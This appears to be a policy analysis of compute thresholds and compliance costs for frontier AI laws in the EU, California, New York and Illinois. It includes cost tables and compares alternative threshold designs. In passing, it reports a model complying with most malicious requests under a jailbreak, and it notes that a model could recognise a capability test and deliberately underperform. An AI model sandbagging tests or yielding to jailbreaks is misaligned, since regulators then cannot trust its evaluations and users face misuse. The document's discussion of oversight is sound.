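The table gives a rough estimate of a small developer's costs in its first year, with one new model and no earlier safety programme. The estimate is based on the assumptions that a person-day costs $2,000 and that the developer tests for all four EU systemic risks, spending 60 to 120 person-days on each, the same as for an independent re-test.

| Task | Person-days | Cost |
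|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | 5–15 | $10,000–30,000 |
| Safety framework | 60–120 | $120,000–240,000 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 240–480 | $480,000–960,000 |
| Red-teaming | 60–150 | $120,000–300,000 |
| Model report | 20–60 | $40,000–120,000 |
| Security for the model's weights | 220–660 | $440,000–1,320,000 |
| Incident monitoring and reports | 20–40 | $40,000–80,000 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | 12–20 | $24,000–40,000 |
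| Replies to regulators | 20–60 | $40,000–120,000 |
| Total | about 660–1,600 | $1.3–3.2 million |

These are staff costs only. The tests also need computing time, and Illinois will require companies to pay for a yearly audit. The EU's repeated questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a serious incident could easily take more time than the whole allowance for replying to regulators.

Testing, red-teaming and security make up about four-fifths of the total. The paperwork alone takes 140 to 315 person-days and costs $270,000 to $630,000. In the EU, a provider of a systemic-risk model must also pay for the testing and security. The American laws allow a weak plan if the developer describes it honestly, so a company could comply for about the cost of the paperwork, though the reviewing office would learn very little from such a filing.

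In California, a covered developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. Incident reporting takes little work in a year with few incidents, but the developer still needs someone on call because it must disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The model report can take little extra work for a company that already writes system cards. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers may include the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate document.

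### A large company and a 30-person laboratory

Arcee has about 30 staff and had raised just under $50 million when it committed $20 million to training its 400-billion-parameter model, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*. The run used 2,048 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. The $20 million works out to more than $12 per chip-hour, so it probably covered data and preparatory work as well as chip rental.

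If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 and Arcee had to build a safety programme from nothing, the full set of tasks would cost 7 to 16 percent of its $20 million and occupy three to seven people full time, a tenth to almost a quarter of the company. Staffing is probably the harder problem, since few of Arcee's engineers are likely to be trained to test models for biological weapons risks.

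The cost would be lower in practice because Arcee publishes its weights. It would need strong security only until release, after which anyone can download them. If it spent nothing extra on security, the cost would fall to between $0.9 million and $1.9 million, or 4 to 9 percent of the training budget.

OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. If a company of that size did five times as much compliance work as the small developer in the table, it would spend $6.6 million to $16 million, or 1.3 to 3.2 percent of that amount. This is at most 0.3 percent of OpenAI's whole research computing budget of about $5 billion. Most of this spending would not be new, because the largest developers were testing their models and publishing system cards before any law required it.

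### Effects on researchers

#### Academics who build models

The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a university can train and study a large model without most of the duties. The exemption is less helpful for a model like Apertus, whose makers want other people to use it. Supplying a model free of charge can still count as placing it on the market if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear when a university's release meets that condition.

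A university that counts as a provider has fairly light duties below the 10^25 threshold. If it publishes the weights and the required information under an open-source licence, it need not supply the technical documentation, though it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. It loses this exemption if the model presents systemic risk. A university consortium just above the threshold would also need to pay for a safety programme, and research grants that include free time on a national supercomputer seldom cover compliance staff.

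In the United States, the revenue test does not protect every university, since several private ones take in billions of dollars a year. New York addresses this by exempting academic research directly, as Eden (2026) notes in *New York's RAISE Act*. A similar exemption would matter much more in other states if they lowered their thresholds to 10^24 than it does at 10^26, where no university can afford a training run.

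#### People who modify large models

Most academics who work with large models start from one someone else trained. The EU treats them as providers only if they modify it using more than a third of the original compute. For a model of 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute costs $7 million to $17 million, which is beyond almost any academic project. Even above that threshold, the Commission says the duties should cover only the modification.

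The rule gives less protection to people who modify smaller models. A third of 10^23 FLOP costs $70,000 to $170,000, which a good grant can cover. For now these people only have to produce some documentation, because the heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP.

Some proposals have separate rules for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The version of the New York law that Eden described in January 2026, before the final amendment, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, enough to buy 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The $500 million revenue test would still have excluded small laboratories.

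Lower thresholds could affect these researchers more through the models they depend on. The European Commission notes that safeguards are easier to remove from an open model, so a developer that publishes its weights may have to do more before release than a company that can patch its product later. If some developers respond by keeping their weights private, researchers lose models whose internals they can study, including for safety research. Nobody has measured how often developers withhold weights for this reason.

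#### Safety staff inside companies

Critics of reporting laws worry that companies will move safety researchers to paperwork. Some researcher time will almost certainly go to reporting, since the people who ran the tests are best able to write the testing sections of a model report. How much is harder to judge, because companies don't publish how their safety teams spend their time.

The table suggests that the paperwork would occupy one person or slightly more at a small developer, and three to seven people at a company doing five times as much. This is a modest loss for a safety team of a hundred but a serious one for a team of five. The loss also comes just before a release, when the same people are busy testing the model. But a legal duty gives a safety team a strong argument for its budget when a company wants to ship quickly.

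#### Independent experts

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to California's law, illustrates the shortage of independent experts. It lists 13 writers and five advisers. By the time the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in November, one writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries. Another writer had joined Anthropic, and one adviser had joined OpenAI. California has gained someone who knows the law well, but the two who joined developers can no longer independently review their new employers.

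A lower threshold makes this shortage worse because developers and the reviewing office both need more specialists at the same time. In the table, testing and red-teaming take 300 to 630 person-days, or one and a half to three specialists for each small developer. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would cover roughly 8 to 19 more organisations before any revenue test. If none of them already had testers, they would need between 10 and 55 specialists. Many do have testers, so the lower end is more likely.

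### Whether lower thresholds protect large firms

The main political objection to reporting duties is that they help the companies that can best afford them. In October 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The investment firm a16z makes a similar case against state laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, saying they would burden even small developers with no ties to the state. The free-market think tank FREOPP calls regulatory complexity "a subsidy to incumbents". Sacks and a16z invest in start-ups, and Anthropic is an incumbent, so each side would benefit from the rules it supports.

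Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time. If computing performance per dollar grows 30% a year, as Epoch AI expects, a 10^25 run will cost $6 million to $14 million in five years. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most software start-ups build on other companies' models and have no reason to spend even $6 million on training their own. Safety advocates object that the same draft is too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

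The revenue test is the best answer to the objection. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 0.3 to 0.6 percent of it on the tasks in the table, which is unlikely to put it out of business. With this test, lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would cost Arcee almost nothing in New York or California. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt from the full duties.

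The EU has no revenue test, so the objection is stronger there. Under the Act, the Code of Practice should reflect differences in size between providers and give small companies simpler ways to comply. This can shorten the documents, but it can't do much about the cost of testing a model properly, and a company's small size doesn't make its model safer.

Supporters also reply that the large developers already do most of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* finds that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. That is a good answer to the complaint that the law burdens those companies, but not to the complaint about entrenchment, because incumbents pay little extra while a newcomer pays for everything. Brookings also expects safety reports to become normal in procurement and fundraising, so start-ups that the law exempts might have to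 produce them anyway for customers or investors.

No study has yet measured whether these laws have changed who trains large models. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the effect is probably close to zero, since a company that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run can also pay for a safety team. At a threshold of 10^24 applied regardless of revenue, compliance costs of up to 16 percent of the training budget could well lead some small laboratories to train smaller models or stay out of the EU.

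### Filing under several laws

A developer that operates in the EU and all three states must follow four sets of rules, but it can use one framework for several of them, as Anthropic does for California and the EU. A separate framework for each of the four laws would have taken a developer another 180 to 360 person-days, or $360,000 to $720,000.

Incident reports are harder to combine because an incident that falls under all four laws must be reported to a different office in each place, and the deadlines differ. It makes sense for a company to write one report in time for the shortest deadline and adapt it for the other offices, but it must first decide whether the event meets each law's definition of an incident.

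All three states have prepared for a federal law that might overlap with theirs. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that once a state agency decides a federal standard is at least as strict as the state's own, a developer may file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. If the developer then breaks that standard, it violates state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. These clauses save no work until there is a suitable federal standard, and they don't let a developer satisfy one state by filing in another.

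A bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further and override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This would remove duplication between states, though companies that sell in Europe would still have to file there.

More states may join in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which would make it easier to reuse documents. But the new bills differ in whom they cover. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that Michigan's bill has no compute threshold and applies to any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company like MiniMax could meet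 that test without ever having trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and would have to track its spending as well as its compute to find out.

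## Choosing and revising the threshold

If the threshold is too high, a developer can release a dangerous model without telling anyone how it tested the model, and if it is too low, reviewers spend their time on harmless models and companies pay for reports that protect nobody. No threshold avoids both errors, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still consider compute the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

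The cost of each error depends on what the law requires. A small developer's first full safety programme costs roughly $1.3 million to $3.2 million. To pay for itself, it would need to lower the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, the level at which the American definition starts, by between 1 in 770 and 1 in 310. A notification that takes one person-day and costs $2,000 would need to lower the chance by only 1 in 500,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a particular model, but the comparison shows why the same compute threshold can be too low for requiring a full safety programme and too high for requiring a notification.

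### The case for a lower figure

People who want a lower threshold argue that training compute increasingly understates what a model can do, partly because training methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in December 2026.

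The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model fits this estimate. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule. V3 was released in December 2024 and beat the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on most standard tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so V3 needed about a sixth of the compute 21 months later, equal to a halving every eight months.

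Small training runs may have gained less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 to a change in model design whose advantage grows with scale. This weakens the case for a threshold of 10^22 FLOP more than the case for one of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is already large.

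Another reason is that models can do more computation on each question after training. DeepSeek built its R1 model by training V3 to reason at length before answering. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of what V3 had needed. On AIME, a mathematics competition, V3 scored 39 percent and R1 scored 80 percent. The American laws count the extra training, but adding 5 percent hardly changes the total. Lowering the threshold would address this poorly, though, because a model's ability depends partly on how much computing power its user applies. Reviewers would learn more if developers had to test their models with ample computing power.

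Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on AIME, a mathematics exam, after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The same base model scored 47 percent when trained by trial and error instead.

The EU's count includes compute used to generate training data, but that captures little of the teacher's contribution. If each of the 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, generating them would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of V3's training compute. Casper and colleagues point out that the cost of under $6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 left out the cost of an R1 model that had helped to train it. Counting the teacher's own training compute would address this gap more directly than lowering the threshold. New York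 had a separate rule for models trained with a teacher, but dropped it before the law took effect.

With these changes, models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now be quite capable. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 after initial training of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That November, a version trained to reason and using tools scored 44.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 41.7 percent.

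High scores don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe. The US federal centre tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A model trained with less compute can therefore be less capable than the leading models but easier to misuse. The evidence that models trained with 10^24 operations have dangerous abilities is much weaker than the evidence that they have useful ones.

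### The case for a higher figure

Critics usually complain that the EU's threshold no longer picks out exceptional models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The largest known training run used about 50 times the threshold amount. But a model doesn't become safer because somebody else trains a larger one, so distance from the frontier can't alone determine where the threshold should be.

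Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that reviewers have already seen the abilities of a model that trails the frontier. Pistillo and colleagues make the related point that responsible frontier developers can give society time to prepare defences before an ability spreads. Officials can learn about the ability itself from earlier models, but the DeepSeek tests show why this doesn't settle whether a later model has adequate safeguards. An official who has reviewed one company's well-protected model with hacking abilities still knows nothing about the protections on a cheaper rival.

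Reviewers' limited time is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold. With 23 reviewers, an office could spend about 1,000 hours on each of the 34 new models forecast above 10^26 in 2028. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 10^25 without funding more staff, the office would have about 700 hours for each of 48 models. Under the higher forecast for small models, it would have about 160 models and about 215 hours for each, which is enough to review the documents but not to re-test the model.

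Triage would avoid most of this loss if the law lets the office choose which reports to review, but developers of harmless models would still pay to write their reports.

Unread reports can do harm if customers, investors or legislators assume an official has checked them. Enron's investors could see that the company filed its accounts with a federal regulator, but not that the regulator had stopped reading them. Nobody has measured whether AI safety reports create the same false confidence. An office could reduce the risk cheaply by publishing a list of the reports it has received and how thoroughly it reviewed each one.

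France and Germany have pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. That is a legitimate reason to raise the threshold, but it would apply even if the AI Office had all the staff it needed to review disclosures.

### The value of a filing nobody has read

A filing can be useful before anyone in government reads it, because it commits the developer to what it says. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a covered developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer makes a material change, such as dropping a promised test the week before a release, it must also publish its reasons.

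A published commitment matters most when something has gone wrong or an employee speaks up. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model with its safeguards removed, and an engineer knows it skipped the test. She can point to the broken promise instead of only saying that her employer was careless, and the attorney general can compare the promise with what happened without first settling how dangerous the model is. California requires employers to tell staff about their rights and to keep an anonymous reporting channel, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

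This benefit depends on the wording of each framework. A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing has committed to almost nothing. The California law also excuses false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time, which protects honest mistakes but makes some cases harder to prove. Someone should therefore check each framework for firm commitments when it arrives, which is much quicker than judging the science. New York State Senator Gounardes's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have the state's AI office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

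Enforcement after the fact can also come too late to protect people. Enron's false accounts helped prosecutors convict several of its executives, but by then its investors had lost their money. The usefulness of unread filings in later enforcement is a good reason to require short, specific commitments from more developers, but a weaker reason to require 200-page reports, because most of those pages describe test results rather than commitments.

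### One small model under seven designs

Lawmakers have alternatives to a single compute figure. Suppose a firm with 40 staff and $30 million in yearly revenue spends about $7 million to $15 million on computing to train a capable model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It has 200 business customers in the EU and lets anyone download the weights. The case is realistic because Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with close to this amount of compute.

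| Design | Is the example covered? | When a developer can know | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure of 10^25 or 10^26 | No | Before training | Rises as training runs grow |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | No | Once officials publish the figure | About 14–16 new models a year |
| Compute plus $500 million in revenue | No, even at 10^24 | Before training, if revenue is predictable | Rises more slowly |
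| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, if tests find them | After training | Someone must test every candidate |
| Number of users | Not at release | As customers sign up | A few popular models |
| Company research spending above $100 million | No | When it sets its budget | Few companies, possibly many models |
| Tiers starting at 10^24 | Yes, with a short notification | Before training | Many notices, fewer full reports |

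A fixed figure is the easiest to plan around. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's recitals, a provider is expected to know before training ends that it will pass the threshold, because it has to allocate the compute in advance. The firm in the example would have only the lighter duties for general-purpose models in the EU, and no duties under the frontier laws in the three American states.

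#### A threshold that follows the frontier

Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year above a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run, which would let an office plan its staff years ahead. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so this threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To include the example, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 0.6 percent of the largest run. In Kumar and Manning's central case, that would cover about 33 new models a year, and probably more, since the forecasts miss many small models.

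Developers don't know how much compute their rivals have used, so an official would have to publish the figure, perhaps once a year. The largest company could also raise the threshold for everyone else by training one enormous model. The threshold also follows compute instead of ability. The largest known training run hardly grew between early 2025 and late 2026, so the threshold would have barely changed while models became much more capable.

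#### Money as a second test

Casper and colleagues propose a test that, unlike the revenue test, would widen a law's coverage. It has separate triggers for compute and development cost, and meeting either would be enough. They argue that a developer could otherwise stay under a compute limit by paying people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute. A cost trigger of $5 million, the amount in the rule New York dropped, would cover the firm in the example. It would also cover many harmless models, and more developers would need accountants to determine whether the law applied to them.

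Other proposals regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for rules aimed at the large companies that develop the most powerful models. One possible trigger is a company's yearly research spending. Company-level rules suit the risks of internal use because the duties don't depend on a particular model crossing a threshold. A spending threshold of $100 million, as in the first part of Michigan's test, would cover MiniMax but not the firm in the example. Because such rules deliberately exempt small firms, they can do little about a capable model from one.

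#### Capabilities and users

Governor Newsom raised the main objection to compute thresholds when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024. He asked whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly criticises the EU's reliance on a single quantity.

A capability trigger answers this objection but depends on test results to determine which models must be tested. If developers run the tests, a careless developer can miss a dangerous ability and so escape the duty to report it. The same would happen if a model recognised the test and underperformed. Developers also can't know before training whether the law will cover them.

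The firm in the example is an easier case because its weights are public. Officials could download the model and run a standard set of questions without asking permission, but only after everyone else could download it too. Such a test works better as a backstop for models below the compute threshold than as the main trigger. The EU already has such a backstop, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

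One criterion for that decision is how many people use the model. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain that the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users. They propose that larger providers report monthly user numbers to officials. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question has little effect on one person, but if millions use it, it could shift public opinion without being especially capable.

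Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The number of users is therefore a poor substitute for compute in a law about weapons or loss of control, where one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. User counts would also miss much of the use of the model in the example, which has only 200 registered business customers, because people who run downloaded copies on their own machines don't register with anyone.

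#### Short notices below full reports

Among these designs, only capability tests and tiers could cover the example at release, and only tiers would let the firm know before training that it was covered. Under tiers, the firm would send a notice stating how much compute it used, how it counted that compute, whose models' outputs it trained on and whether it planned to release the weights. The notice could also include results from a few standard safety tests. The office could then ask for a full report if anything in the notice was worrying.

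The extra work would be manageable even if the forecasts badly undercount small models. On the higher estimate, about 420 new models would pass 10^24 in 2028. At two hours each, reading their notices would take 840 hours, a little over half of one reviewer's year. If one notice in 20 led to a paper review, the office would need another two or three people. Giving all 420 models a full review would take about 280 people.

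The weakness of notices is that they rely on the developer's honesty, and a small foreign developer might not send one. The penalty for a false or missing notice would have to be large enough to matter to a company with $30 million in revenue, and the office would need to check a few notices at random.

The EU already has a lower tier, but the AI Office doesn't receive a notice for each model in it. The Commission raised that tier's threshold before the rules took effect. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft guidelines set it at 10^22 FLOP, rather than the final 10^23. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the official examples that falls between the two thresholds, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

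### Who can change the figure

#### The European Union

The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. A delegated act adopted in January 2027 would therefore normally take effect in April at the earliest.

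The law doesn't make clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same ability takes less compute. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leading models.

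Governments have asked for a revision since before the rules applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that in January 2025 France wanted a new threshold by that August. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission was therefore more likely to change the threshold than to develop alternatives to it.

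By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July, which includes the Omnibus amendments, keeps 10^25, and there was no sign of a delegated act by early December. In a study for the Commission's research centre (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods. Casper and colleagues propose reviewing thresholds every three or six months. Changing the threshold that often would keep it current but make it hard for a developer to know which rules will apply when a long training run ends.

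#### California and New York

California's legislature kept control of the threshold. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and what thresholds federal law or international standards use. Its recommendations must keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier" and at well-resourced developers, so it is more likely to recommend raising the threshold than lowering it. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no report from the department so far.

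New York also sets its threshold by statute. The state's AI office may write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the threshold (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*). From January 2028, the office will publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments. Gounardes's bill concerns what frameworks must contain.

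Congress could act before California or New York does, but neither Anthropic's draft bill nor the Obernolte–Trahan draft had become law by early December 2026. Both states' thresholds were still 10^26 at that point.
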